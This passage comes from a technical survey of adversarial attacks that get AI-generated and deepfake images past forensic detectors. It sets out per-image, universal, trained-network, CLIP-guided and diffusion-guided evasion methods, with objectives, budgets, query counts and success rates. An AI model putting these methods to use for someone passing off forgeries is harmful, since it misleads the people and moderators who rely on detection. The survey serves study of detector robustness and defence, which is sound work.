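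Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied the same question with 60 detectors of manipulated or generated faces. They varied the network design, the earlier training and the training images separately, and ran two attacks with a budget of 8/255. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were computed on, but averaged only 7.2% and 19.5% on other detectors. Transfer improved when the two detectors had something in common. Sharing a network design helped one attack most, adding 22 percentage points, while sharing the earlier training helped the other most, adding 21.

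An attacker who tries several perturbed versions of each image could do better than these averages. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one version got past the target 64.5% of the time, counting versions from both attacks and all surrogates that had neither the target's design nor its full set of manipulated training images. An attacker would need some feedback from the target to reach that figure, because otherwise they couldn't know which version works.

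### Attacks on reconstruction-based detectors

To get past a reconstruction-based detector, an attacker has to make the fake harder to reproduce. Demchenko and colleagues did this with two objectives, using a generator's encoder $E$ and decoder $D$. The latent attack maximises

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \|E(x) - E(x+\delta)\|_2,$$

which pushes the encoder's output away from the latent of the original image. The decoder then has to work from a latent unlike those it normally handles, and its reconstruction gets worse. The pixel attack maximises the reconstruction error itself:

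$$L_{\text{pixel}} = d\big(x+\delta,\; D(E(x+\delta))\big).$$

Both attacks use PGD and need only an autoencoder, not the detector's own formula or threshold. Demchenko and colleagues tested them against three detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, using 300 fakes from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 real photographs. At a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC had generally fallen to 0.5 or below, so the detectors no longer scored the fakes as more suspicious than the real photographs. RDD resisted the attacks slightly better than the other two.

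The perturbations transferred well within this family. All three detectors were tested on the same altered images, and an attack computed on one generator's autoencoder still worked when the detector used another's, though usually less well. The sample was small, and Demchenko and colleagues caution that the attacks may not work against detectors with trained classifiers.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, included two detectors that do have one, DIRE and LaRE². LaRE² adds noise to the image's latent and measures how well the generator predicts that noise. Attacking DIRE requires a gradient through many diffusion steps, and the standard way to compute it would keep every intermediate state in memory. Jiang and colleagues instead treated the process as a differential equation and solved a companion equation backwards, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of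 steps.

The researchers tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 fake images for each. An attack with full access to the detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy almost to zero on both real and fake images. They attribute this to the weak signal that the detectors measure. For DIRE, the perturbation changed the reconstruction error by about 90% of its original size. Random noise with the same maximum size reduced accuracy much less, and DIRE was still about 85% accurate on FLUX images.

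When Jiang and colleagues computed the perturbations on one detection method and tested them on another, across all combinations of training generators, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. They found that the detectors had started to give every image the same label, rather than guessing at random. On a test set that is half real and half fake, this produces 50% accuracy whichever label it is. The attack helps a forger only if the label is "real", because a detector that labels every image "fake" still catches every fake.

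Their evidence about which label to expect is indirect. They fed the detectors images of pure noise, and AEROBLADE labeled all of them real, while the version of DIRE trained on images from the generator ADM labeled them all fake. If perturbed pictures have the same effect as noise, a transferred attack would defeat AEROBLADE but not that version of DIRE. The AEROBLADE result makes sense because the detector labels a picture real when the autoencoder cannot reproduce it. The result also agrees with what Demchenko and colleagues found when they perturbed only fakes. For DIRE, the 50% figure alone does not show that a forger gains anything.

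### What the pixel budget buys and what it costs

The perturbation budget lets the attacker keep a particular picture, which is useful when the picture is already circulating or its exact content matters. Eddoubi and colleagues describe an AI-generated image that spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market, although people quickly exposed it as fake. A commercial detector rated the image fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers added a perturbation computed on an openly available detector, the commercial detector rated it real with 91% confidence.

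Attacks with larger budgets change the picture more. Eddoubi and colleagues compared perturbed images with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The average was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible. The attack method also matters. In tests by Diao and colleagues at 8/255, images scored 0.94 with FPBA and 0.88 with PGD. A stronger attack may also be more visible. Demchenko and colleagues' pixel attack was generally more effective than their latent attack, but at 3/255 it changed the picture more according to LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference (0.38 compared with 0.24).

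However, these attacks rely on a fine pattern laid over a finished fake. Rounding erased Carlini and Farid's first perturbations, and compression or resizing can disturb stronger ones. The pattern can also make the fake easier to detect. RDD has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can restore the image's latent after noise is added. On 100 unaltered Midjourney images, this score was hardly better than chance, but Demchenko and colleagues found that it improved as the perturbations grew stronger, because they moved the images away from what the model had learned to produce. Adding the score to RDD recovered a good part of its performance against the latent attack, but much less against the pixel attack.

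## Can one perturbation, or one trained network, serve every image?

An attacker who has a detector's weights can compute a single pattern of pixel changes that works on most images, or train a network that does about as well as the best per-image attacks. Both methods alter finished images. After the initial computation, adding the pattern takes almost no time, and the best-studied network takes about a hundredth of a second per image. Their main weakness is that they often fail against detectors of a different kind from the one they targeted.

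### One fixed pattern

A per-image attack lowers the score of a single fake. To find a shared pattern, the attacker lowers the average score over a training set $X$ of fakes:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} f(x+\delta).$$

The gradient is now the average of the gradients for the individual images. Averaging reinforces changes that lower nearly every image's score and tends to cancel out changes that lower some scores but raise others.

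Suppose a detector flags any image that scores above 0.5, and three fakes each score 0.58. The attacker may brighten or darken each of two pixels by up to 5. Darkening the left pixel by 1 lowers all three scores by 0.01. Darkening the right pixel by 1 does the same to the first two scores but raises the third by 0.01. The best shared pattern darkens both pixels by 5. The first two fakes then score 0.48 and pass as real, while the third still scores 0.58. A per-image attack would brighten the right pixel of the third fake instead, and all three would pass.

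If a detector's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, its gradient would be the same for every image, and one shared perturbation would lower each score as much as a per-image attack could. Real detectors are more complicated, but their gradients for different images evidently have a lot in common. One sign of this is the regular grid that Carlini and Farid found when they averaged 2,000 perturbations.

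Carlini and Farid used the same objective for their visible patch, but the patch replaces the pixels in a small square covering about 1% of the image. They computed it on 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. The patch reduced the AUC to 0.085, while flipping the lowest-order bit of 40% of the pixels, chosen separately for each image, only reduced it to 0.27. The patch was more effective because it could change its few pixels by any amount. They designed it to save work, although their per-image attacks already took less than 0.1 seconds each.

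A shared pattern can also be faint. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, computed one without any training images. Their target was a detector of manipulated faces with two groups of neurons, one for "real" and one for "fake", which gives the label of the more active group. They fed the detector nothing but the pattern and minimised

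$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\kappa\, a_{\text{other}}}{a_{\text{wanted}}}\right) - a_{\text{wanted}},$$

where $a_{\text{wanted}}$ is the activity of the group for the label they wanted, $a_{\text{other}}$ is the activity of the other group, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The exponential term gives the search a direction at the start, when a faint pattern barely activates either group.

These patterns cut the detector's average accuracy from 92.0% to 3.2%, while per-image perturbations cut it to zero. On average, viewers rated the visual quality of the shared patterns higher than that of the per-image ones (4.21 compared with 3.45, with a baseline of 4.49), even though the shared patterns changed the pixels more. The patterns were less effective outside the setting they were made for. On faces from other manipulation methods, accuracy fell by 33.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for random noise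 of similar size. On two other detectors, it fell by 19.2 and 24.1 points.

### How a fixed pattern compares with per-image attacks

The comparison by De Rosa and colleagues is the most useful for AI-generated images. Their universal attack accumulated gradients over a large sample of images to produce one pattern for each of eight detectors, four of them convolutional networks and four based on CLIP. Its success rate was always above 70%, compared with 100% for the per-image attacks.

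Like the combined figures from Diao and colleagues, the 70% covers both fakes and photographs. It is based on 1,000 of each, so a pattern could in principle reach 70% while getting well under half of the fakes past the detector. Still, one pattern changed most of the verdicts at a strength that De Rosa and colleagues considered too low to leave visible artefacts.

De Rosa and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer for all four attacks. Perturbations rarely transferred between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors. Within the convolutional group, they transferred well among three detectors but not from those three to the fourth. The fourth had the same basic design as two of the others, but it was the only one of the four to reduce the image's resolution in its first layer. This difference seems to have affected transfer more than the choice of network did.

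Frequency may explain this. Perturbations against the convolutional detectors were strongest at medium to high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while those against the CLIP-based detectors were strongest at medium to low frequencies. When De Rosa and colleagues checked this by removing the highest frequencies from the images, a CLIP-based detector reached its best performance on images too blurred for a comparable convolutional detector to do as well. A pattern that disrupts only fine detail therefore leaves intact much of what a CLIP-based detector uses.

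Even so, a fixed pattern has a practical advantage, because people can use it without knowing how it was made. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) made this argument about face-swap videos in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*. A per-image attack on a video takes expertise, because the attacker must solve an optimisation problem for every frame. Detectors of such videos crop the face in different ways, so Neekhara and colleagues averaged their objective over random shifts, resizing and noise as well as over videos. According to Mamede and colleagues, the resulting pattern worked across frames and videos and transferred to detectors that the attack had not used. However, a pattern that circulates among attackers can also reach defenders, who can then look for it in new images.

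### A network that computes the change

A trained network offers a compromise. The attacker optimises the weights of a network $T$ once, and $T$ then gives each new image its own change. Let $s(x,\delta)$ be 1 if the change $\delta$ gets image $x$ past the detector and 0 if it doesn't. If all attackers may make the same changes, then

$$\max_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_x[s(x,\delta)] \;\le\; \max_{T} \mathbb{E}_x[s(x,T(x)-x)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} s(x,\delta)\Big].$$

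The best network does at least as well as the best fixed pattern, because a flexible enough network could add that pattern to every image. Neither the network nor the fixed pattern can beat the best per-image attack.

Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, trained a small network of this kind against detectors of GAN images. Its loss was a weighted sum of how much the output differed from the original and how far the detector was from calling it real. With access to the detector, the network fooled it on 93.7% of faces and 91.6% of pictures of objects. PGD, set to produce images of similar quality, fooled the detector on 92.9% of faces and 73.7% of objects.

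They also trained networks against six or seven detectors at once and tested them on one they had left out. The average success rates were 75.1% for faces and 70.3% for objects, compared with 10% or less for faces and between 45% and 60% for objects with per-image attacks. But the comparison favours the network, since it learned from several detectors together and the per-image attacks apparently used one at a time. Eddoubi and colleagues later showed that optimising a per-image perturbation against several detectors helps it transfer too. Despite its high averages, the network did poorly against some detectors, and on objects it got only 8.5% of the fakes past one of the eight.

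### Tricker

Awad and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison of a trained network with recent per-image attacks. They call the network Tricker, a name they took from an earlier system, Adversarial Reality. It is an autoencoder with about 8 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It takes in a finished fake $x$ and outputs an altered version $\tilde{x} = T_\theta(x)$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

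$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{RMSE}(x,\tilde{x}).$$

The first term is for evasion. $p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})$ is the pair of probabilities that the detector gives to "real" and "fake", and $q = (1, 0)$ is the pair the attacker wants. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. Because $q$ puts all its weight on "real", the divergence reduces to $-\log p(\text{real} \mid \tilde{x})$. It is about 4.6 when the detector gives "real" a probability of 1%, 0.7 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Training therefore pushes images past the threshold, but with diminishing gains beyond it.

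The second term, for fidelity, is the root mean square difference between the pixels of the original and the output. It penalizes large changes, but Tricker has no strict limit on them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between evasion and fidelity. In a test with one detector and one generator, the success rate reached nearly 99% after three passes through the training data with a small $\beta$, but levelled off at around 82% with a large $\beta$. Awad and colleagues also compared three network designs at a low $\beta$. All three got almost every fake past the detector, but they differed in how well they preserved the picture.

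The main experiment covered four detectors:

- GramNet, a convolutional network that examines texture;
- RINE, which uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers;
- D³, which uses CLIP to compare an image with a copy whose patches have been shuffled;
- SPAI, which models the frequencies of real images.

The fakes came from BigGAN (a GAN), VQDM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (diffusion models), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a flow-matching model) and VAR (an autoregressive model that builds an image from coarse to fine). Awad and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 20 combinations, using 4,000 images and keeping 2,000 for evaluation.

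Tricker was compared with MIG and MuMoDIG, two per-image attacks designed to transfer between image classifiers. Both build on integrated gradients, a method for working out which pixels influenced a network's decision. Before any attack, the detectors' average recall, the share of fakes they caught, was 90.4%. When the attacks had access to the detector, it fell to 0.71% under Tricker, 1.56% under MIG and 0.35% under MuMoDIG. These differences hardly matter, since all three attacks got at least 98% of the fakes through on average. Tricker was more consistent than MIG, under which the GramNet detector still caught 17.6% of VAR images.

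The 0.71% may be slightly optimistic. Awad and colleagues used validation images to decide when to stop training, and these seem to have included the 2,000 evaluation images. They did not train on those images, though, so the effect is probably small.

### Are Tricker's images better?

On average, Tricker's outputs were closer to the originals. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) for each detector, averaged over the five generators.

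| Detector attacked | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 0.937 | 0.752 | 0.749 |
| GramNet | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| RINE | 0.968 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| SPAI | 0.958 | 0.836 | 0.984 |
| Average | 0.954 | 0.829 | 0.867 |

Tricker also had the lowest (best) average LPIPS, at 0.04 compared with 0.19 for MIG and 0.15 for MuMoDIG. But its lead comes from particular detectors. Both per-image attacks preserved the picture better than Tricker against GramNet, and MuMoDIG also did so against SPAI.

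The pixel budget also affects this comparison. MIG and MuMoDIG used a budget of 16/255, twice the common 8/255, because larger changes transfer better. An attacker who has the detector's weights doesn't need transfer and could use a smaller budget. The results of De Rosa and colleagues suggest that this would barely reduce the attack's success. Their per-image attacks succeeded every time, even on CLIP-based detectors, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher means closer to the original) above 36 decibels. MIG and MuMoDIG reached only about 28 decibels against the CLIP-based D³ and RINE, and Tricker averaged 34 over all four detectors. Awad and colleagues therefore show that Tricker preserves images better than two attacks tuned for transfer, but they don't show that trained networks preserve images better than per-image attacks in general.

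The two kinds of attack also leave different flaws. In the worst examples against D³, Tricker left ring-like marks, a reddish tint on sand and a dark spot below a dog's nose, but the subject stayed recognisable. The per-image attacks tended to spread noise over the whole picture.

### When does the training pay off?

Tricker takes about 13 milliseconds per image regardless of the detector, because it doesn't use the detector after training. MIG and MuMoDIG repeatedly compute gradients through the detector for each image, which is slow when the detector is large. Tricker was 28 to 1,195 times faster than MIG and 37 to 420 times faster than MuMoDIG.

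However, Tricker must first be trained, which took an average of just under two and a half hours on a single graphics card. Awad and colleagues calculated a break-even point, the number of images after which Tricker takes less time overall. For D³, training took about 9,580 seconds and Tricker then saved 15.77 seconds per image compared with MIG, so it is faster overall from the 608th image onwards.

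| Detector | Training time | MIG, per image | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 5.55 s | 608 images | 1,730 images |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 0.49 s | 7,956 images | 5,954 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 2.16 s | 1,296 images | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 2.35 s | 1,322 images | 4,998 images |

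For someone with a few dozen fakes, the per-image attacks are quicker in every case. Tricker would need more images to break even against a simpler per-image attack. If that attack took 0.1 seconds per image on GramNet, roughly the upper limit that Carlini and Farid reported for their own detector and hardware, the break-even point would be about 33,000 images. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to generate the 4,000 training images.

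### Other generators and other detectors

Less training is needed per image if one network can handle several generators, and Tricker usually could. Awad and colleagues tested each network on images from the four generators it had not seen, with the detector unchanged, and recall still fell substantially in most cases. In the weakest result they highlight, networks trained on other generators left D³'s recall on BigGAN images at 42.6%. Networks trained on VQDM images transferred best, and their outputs also tended to stay closest to the originals. Tricker therefore seems to learn weaknesses of the detector that don't depend much on which generator made the image. It also needs no access to the generator, so it can alter images from closed commercial services.

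It transferred less well to other detectors. The table gives average recall on the three detectors that each attack had not used.

| | Average recall on other detectors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| Tricker | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| MuMoDIG | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| MIG | 45.8% | 54.2% |

The per-image attacks transferred better, and their large budget probably helped, though it also put them at a disadvantage on image quality.

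The results behind Tricker's average vary widely between pairs of detectors. Networks trained against RINE left GramNet with 6.2% recall on images from unfamiliar generators, but networks trained against GramNet left RINE with 96.4%, so that attack was useless. Between the two CLIP-based detectors, networks trained against D³ left RINE with 16.8% recall, while those trained against RINE left D³ with 47.8%. An attacker who doesn't know the target therefore has to choose the surrogate carefully.

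JPEG compression also weakened Tricker more than it weakened the per-image attacks. After Awad and colleagues compressed the altered images, the detector used in training caught 32% of Tricker's but less than 1% of MIG's.

### Attacks meant for any detector

A network can also be trained without a detector. In *ISPCloak*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) use networks trained for ordinary photographic tasks to make fakes resemble camera output. They argue that generated images lack the relationship between brightness and sensor noise found in real photographs. Brighter areas of a photograph have more noise because the number of photons reaching the sensor varies randomly, and this variation grows with the amount of light.

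Their method first removes some of the fine detail in which generators leave traces. A second network converts the picture into an estimate of the camera's raw sensor data, to which the method adds noise based on the physical model. The same network then converts the data back into a normal picture, as a camera's software would. The process takes tens of milliseconds and uses no detector gradients. Zhao and colleagues report higher success rates than gradient-based and diffusion-based attacks. If other tests confirm this, an attacker could avoid the choice of surrogate that limits Tricker, at least until detectors are trained to recognise the simulated noise.

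*Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal" in yet another sense. Its attack, ForgeryEraser, is a per-image attack that computes a new perturbation for every image within a pixel budget. The paper calls it universal because it works on several detectors without using any of them. All the detectors tested rely on CLIP or a close variant, and CLIP's weights are public.

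CLIP places images and text in the same space of numbers, where a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. Li and colleagues wrote short descriptions of authentic images, such as ones that mention natural sensor noise, and of generated images, such as ones that mention waxy skin. For an altered image with CLIP embedding $z$, the attack minimises

$$\sum_{a \in A_{\text{real}}} \big(1-\cos(z,a)\big) + \lambda \sum_{a \in A_{\text{fake}}} \cos(z,a),$$

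where $A_{\text{real}}$ and $A_{\text{fake}}$ are the embeddings of the two sets of descriptions and $\lambda$ balances the two sums. The cosine is larger when two embeddings point in more similar directions. The perturbation therefore moves the image towards the descriptions of authentic pictures and away from the others. (The full version adds up this loss over CLIP's last two layers.)

The table gives the results for fully synthetic images with a budget of 8/255.

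| Detector | Fakes caught before | Fakes caught after | Real images labelled correctly before | Real images labelled correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA | 99.5% | 26.5% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| AIDE | 96.5% | 14.2% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| FakeVLM | 99.3% | 37.6% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| LEGION | 74.7% | 0.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The last column is for real images that Li and colleagues altered in the same way. Detectors labelled these images correctly slightly more often than before, so the attack pushes images towards "real" rather than just making the labels random. As a check, Li and colleagues tried perturbations that moved the embedding away from its starting point in no particular direction. FakeVLM still detected 80.7% of the fakes under these perturbations, and LEGION detected 34.5%.

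SIDA and FakeVLM also explain their verdicts in words, and the attack changed the explanations along with the labels. For a generated picture of a clock, SIDA's explanation cited physically incorrect reflections before the attack and physically accurate light after it. A moderator who reads the explanation to check the label would therefore find false support for the wrong label.

These results are stronger than most of the transfer results for Tricker, MIG and MuMoDIG, but they apply to a narrower group of detectors. Li and colleagues did not test ForgeryEraser on detectors without a CLIP-type encoder, and De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations computed on CLIP-based detectors rarely fool convolutional ones. Detectors built on DINOv3, which lead the recent comparison by Zhou and colleagues, don't use CLIP either.

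## How are evasive images generated one at a time?

An attacker who runs the generator can use a detector to guide each image during generation. The image need not stay close to an original, so the attacker can drop the limit on pixel changes, although each image still needs its own search. One recent attack, TIGA, got all its test images past each of four detectors, but it needs the detector's scores and about 1,000 queries per image.

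### Guidance by a detector

The idea comes from classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced to make a diffusion model generate a requested kind of object. At each generation step, a classifier's gradient shows how to change the unfinished picture to make the requested label more likely. An attacker can use a detector as the classifier and request the label "real", but this requires white-box access to the detector, as Dehdashtian and colleagues point out.

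Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, derive how large the nudge should be. Many diffusion models add fresh noise at each step, so the next latent is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' theorem, the attacker should draw instead from that distribution multiplied by the detector's probability of "real". If the logarithm of this probability has slope $g$ near $\mu$, the product is a normal distribution with the same variance and the mean

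$$\mu + \sigma^2 g.$$

In practice, the attacker also multiplies the nudge $\sigma^2 g$ by a strength setting.

Suppose the latent is a single number with mean 2, and the slope is 0.8. Early on, when the variance is 0.25, the nudge moves the mean to 2.2. Near the end, when the variance is 0.01, it moves the mean only to 2.008. Both shifts are smaller than the random variation at that step, so the latent stays close to values the generator could have produced without the nudge.

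Detectors are trained on finished images, which makes it difficult to use them to guide an image while it is being generated. Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect in the early steps because the classifier could not interpret noisy images. One solution is to estimate the finished image at each step and run the detector on that estimate. Another is to finish the image, score it with the detector, adjust the starting noise and generate the image again.

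*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes how to attack two detectors by adjusting only the starting noise. One image can take up to 100 rounds of 35 generation steps, or 3,500 steps instead of 35. Computing a gradient through many generation steps also takes a lot of memory, as it does in attacks on DIRE. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) uses a shortcut to avoid this.

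### Where the nudge enters

Three attacks from 2023 apply the nudge in different places. Their developers tested them on object classifiers, but the same objectives work with a detector's score.

DiffPGD changes the pixels of an existing image. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, add some noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model, which tends to wash out artificial patterns. If $R(x)$ is the cleaned copy of image $x$, the objective for a detector is

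$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} f\big(R(x+\delta)\big).$$

Plain PGD has the same objective without $R$. Patterns that the cleaning would remove don't lower the score, so the search favours changes that survive it. When Xue and colleagues put a similar cleaning step in front of a classifier, DiffPGD's perturbed images fooled it 88% of the time and PGD's 35%. DiffPGD is only partly unrestricted, since it keeps a budget of 16/255 for the perturbed image. The cleaned copy, which looks more natural, has no limit of its own. (Dehdashtian and colleagues later compared steering with a transferred version of DiffPGD.)

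DiffAttack also starts from an existing image but changes its latent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, run the generation process backwards for a few steps to get a partly noisy latent, from which the generator can rebuild the image. They then adjust this latent until the rebuilt image fools a surrogate. The objective also includes a term that draws the diffusion model's attention away from the labelled object, which helps the attack transfer to other models, and a term that preserves the image's layout.

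AdvDiff needs no existing image. It adjusts the latents between steps and the starting noise over several rounds. In tests by Dai and colleagues against a classifier trained to resist PGD, it succeeded 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a strong pixel attack with a budget of 8/255. It took about 9 seconds per image, while the pixel attack took 0.5 seconds. Later work has reduced the number of steps. In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) adjust the image during only part of the process and report a tenfold speed-up over earlier diffusion attacks.

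### StealthDiffusion: refining a finished fake

A diffusion model adds traces of generation to any picture that passes through it. This is a problem when attacking detectors, which look for such traces, but not when attacking object classifiers. Zhou, Kuang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real photographs in *StealthDiffusion*. Four detectors each recognised at least 99.4% of the photographs as genuine, but only 78.6% to 92.3% after the photographs had gone through a standard autoencoder.

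Their attack therefore has a step for removing these traces. It takes a finished fake and proceeds as follows:

1. PGD adds a small perturbation, computed on a surrogate detector, with a budget of 4/255.
2. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns the result into a latent. The attack adds noise, removes it again and adjusts the latent to lower the surrogate's score.
3. A modified decoder produces the final image. Zhou and colleagues trained it to match the average noise spectrum of real photographs, and it also receives fine detail directly from the encoder.

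They tested the attack on 800 fakes from eight sets of generated images. The table shows how often images computed using one surrogate detector, a Swin transformer, evaded three other detectors. Images with higher PSNR and SSIM are closer to the originals.

| Attack | EfficientNet | ResNet-50 | DeiT | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.0% | 54.5% | 39.1% | 34.2 | 0.86 |
| DiffPGD | 37.9% | 54.4% | 33.1% | 32.7 | 0.90 |
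| DiffAttack | 24.3% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 26.3 | 0.75 |
| StealthDiffusion | 77.0% | 73.3% | 63.0% | 35.1 | 0.91 |

DiffPGD and DiffAttack did no better than plain PGD, which fits the idea that diffusion leaves traces. The change of task may also have made DiffAttack less effective, because it works by drawing attention away from a named object. Here the name was "AI-generated Image", which doesn't refer to any particular part of a picture.

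StealthDiffusion's lead comes only partly from the initial perturbation. Without that step, it got 63.3% of the images past EfficientNet, compared with 46.6% for the perturbation alone. Its success rate against a fine-tuned version of UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector, also depended on the surrogate, ranging from 18.6% to 61.1%.

### TIGA: asking the target during generation

*TIGA*, from July 2026, combines guidance with black-box access. The attacker has several surrogate detectors, can query the target for its confidence score, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. No source image is needed, only random noise and a description of the picture. At each generation step, the attack does the following:

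1. It estimates the finished latent from the current noisy one and decodes it into a preview.
2. It averages the surrogates' gradients to get a first guess at a useful direction. (It reuses this guess for a few steps to save time.)
3. It mixes the guess with random directions to get ten trial directions. For each of these, it moves the estimated latent slightly forwards and slightly backwards and asks the target to score both previews.
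4. It averages the trial directions, giving more weight to those that changed the score more, and combines the result with the directions from earlier steps.
5. It adds the combined direction to the actual latent, strongly at first and more weakly later, after damping its fine detail.

If the target's probability of "real" is 0.30 after a move forwards in one direction and 0.20 after a move backwards, that direction gets a positive weight. If another direction gives 0.24 forwards and 0.26 backwards, it gets a small negative weight, so the attack moves slightly backwards along it. The attack uses the surrogates only to choose which directions to test, and the target's outputs can correct those choices.

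With ten directions, two queries for each and 50 steps, one picture takes 1,000 queries.

The researchers generated faces from a layout and a text description. They trained four detectors of different designs (ResNet-50, EfficientNet, DeiT and Swin) on images from the same generator, and each was more than 95% accurate. Each detector served in turn as the target, with the other three as surrogates. The table gives averages over the four targets. BRISQUE estimates image quality without comparing the image to an original, and lower scores are better.

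| Attack | Success rate | BRISQUE | Queries to the target | Surrogates | Pixel budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.5% | 102 | none | one | 16/255 |
| PGD | 72.7% | 36 | none | one | 16/255 |
| SimBA | 70.9% | 27 | up to 1,000 | none | 16/255 |
| Square | 99.8% | 64 | up to 1,000 | none | 16/255 |
| BruSLe | 97.1% | 35 | up to 1,000 | none | 16/255 |
| R²BA | 99.6% | 25 | up to 1,000 | none | 16/255 |
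| TIGA | 100% | 20 | 1,000 | three | none |

FGSM is a one-step version of PGD. SimBA, Square and BruSLe search for pixel changes by querying the target detector, and R²BA searches for combinations of ordinary effects such as blur, noise and compression. R²BA's quality score is uncertain because the paper gives an average of 24.9, but the four scores it lists average 27.7.

TIGA also transferred to detectors it had never used. UnivFD accepted 21.3% of the unattacked fakes as real, and between 47.2% and 68.4% of TIGA's, depending on which detector the attack had targeted. For a newer detector, Effort, the share rose from 22.1% to between 67.0% and 86.3%, and for another, PGC, from 4.3% to between 22.2% and 49.1%. According to the paper, the pixel attacks stayed close to the unattacked rate on these three detectors, but BruSLe reached 54% to 60% on Effort. TIGA's percentages are all consistent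 with a sample of 212 images and those for unattacked fakes with a sample of 700, so the two groups may not have contained the same images. The other two unseen detectors, DIRE and a GAN-era network, already missed most of the fakes without any attack, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

Post-processing weakened TIGA only moderately. The researchers blurred, resized, compressed or added noise to the images in 20 ways and tested them on all four detectors. The lowest success rate was 72.8%, under heavy blur. Severe JPEG compression (quality 10) left it between 88.9% and 99.3%, and shrinking the images to a quarter of their size left it between 76.5% and 97.9%. R²BA's success rate, by contrast, fell to about 50% against ResNet-50 at a medium JPEG quality. The researchers call TIGA the only method that survives realistic processing, but FGSM also stayed above 84% at every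 level of compression, though its images are much worse.

### Does this avoid the trade-off between strength and quality?

A pixel attack with a larger budget usually succeeds more often but leaves more visible noise. *TIGA* argues that a change made during generation "avoids this tradeoff", because the remaining steps blend it into the picture. The mechanism is plausible, and TIGA had both the highest success rate and the best quality score in the comparison.

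But TIGA had more information than the pixel attacks it was compared with. Although the query budgets were about the same, TIGA also had three surrogates, trained on images from the same generator as the target's training images. None of the pixel attacks could use both surrogates and queries, even though *TIGA* cites earlier methods that combine them. Testing a pixel attack that uses both would have shown how much of TIGA's lead comes from working during generation and how much from the extra information.

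The pixel budgets did not match either. The paper describes 16/255 as a shared limit, but TIGA's images are not constrained to it, and the researchers acknowledge that hair colour or skin tone can change. BRISQUE doesn't register such changes because it scores an image without comparing it to the original. The changes matter only to an attacker who needs a particular picture. The pixel attacks also ran at only one budget, so the results can't show how their image quality would improve at a lower success rate. The comparison included no other attack that works during generation.

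TIGA's own results still show a trade-off. The researchers removed one component at a time:

| Version of TIGA | Success rate | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 20.2 |
| Without the surrogates' first guess | 93.5% | 18.9 |
| Without directions from earlier steps | 88.3% | 17.6 |
| Without damping of fine detail | 99.4% | 25.4 |
| Without queries to the target | 82.8% | 52.5 |

Two of the weaker versions produced cleaner images than the complete attack. Stronger nudges raised both the success rate and the BRISQUE score.

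Other attacks show the same trade-off between success and image quality. Chen and colleagues say that DiffAttack trades imperceptibility for success, because running the generation process further backwards gives the search more freedom but distorts the picture more. AdvDiff raised its generator's FID, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones, from 12.3 to 16.2, and a version that transferred better raised it to 22.8. *Where Detectors Fail* adds a term for realism because optimising for the detector's output alone can produce implausible images.

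The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that these attacks can succeed more often for a given loss of quality. StealthDiffusion provides some of the best support, although its budget also differed from PGD's (4/255 for the first step and no limit afterwards, compared with 8/255). With the Swin surrogate, its images were closer to the originals than PGD's and still fooled the other detectors more often. Dai and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of attack can be clearly compared, since an image made from scratch has no original to measure it against.

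### When the detector returns only a label

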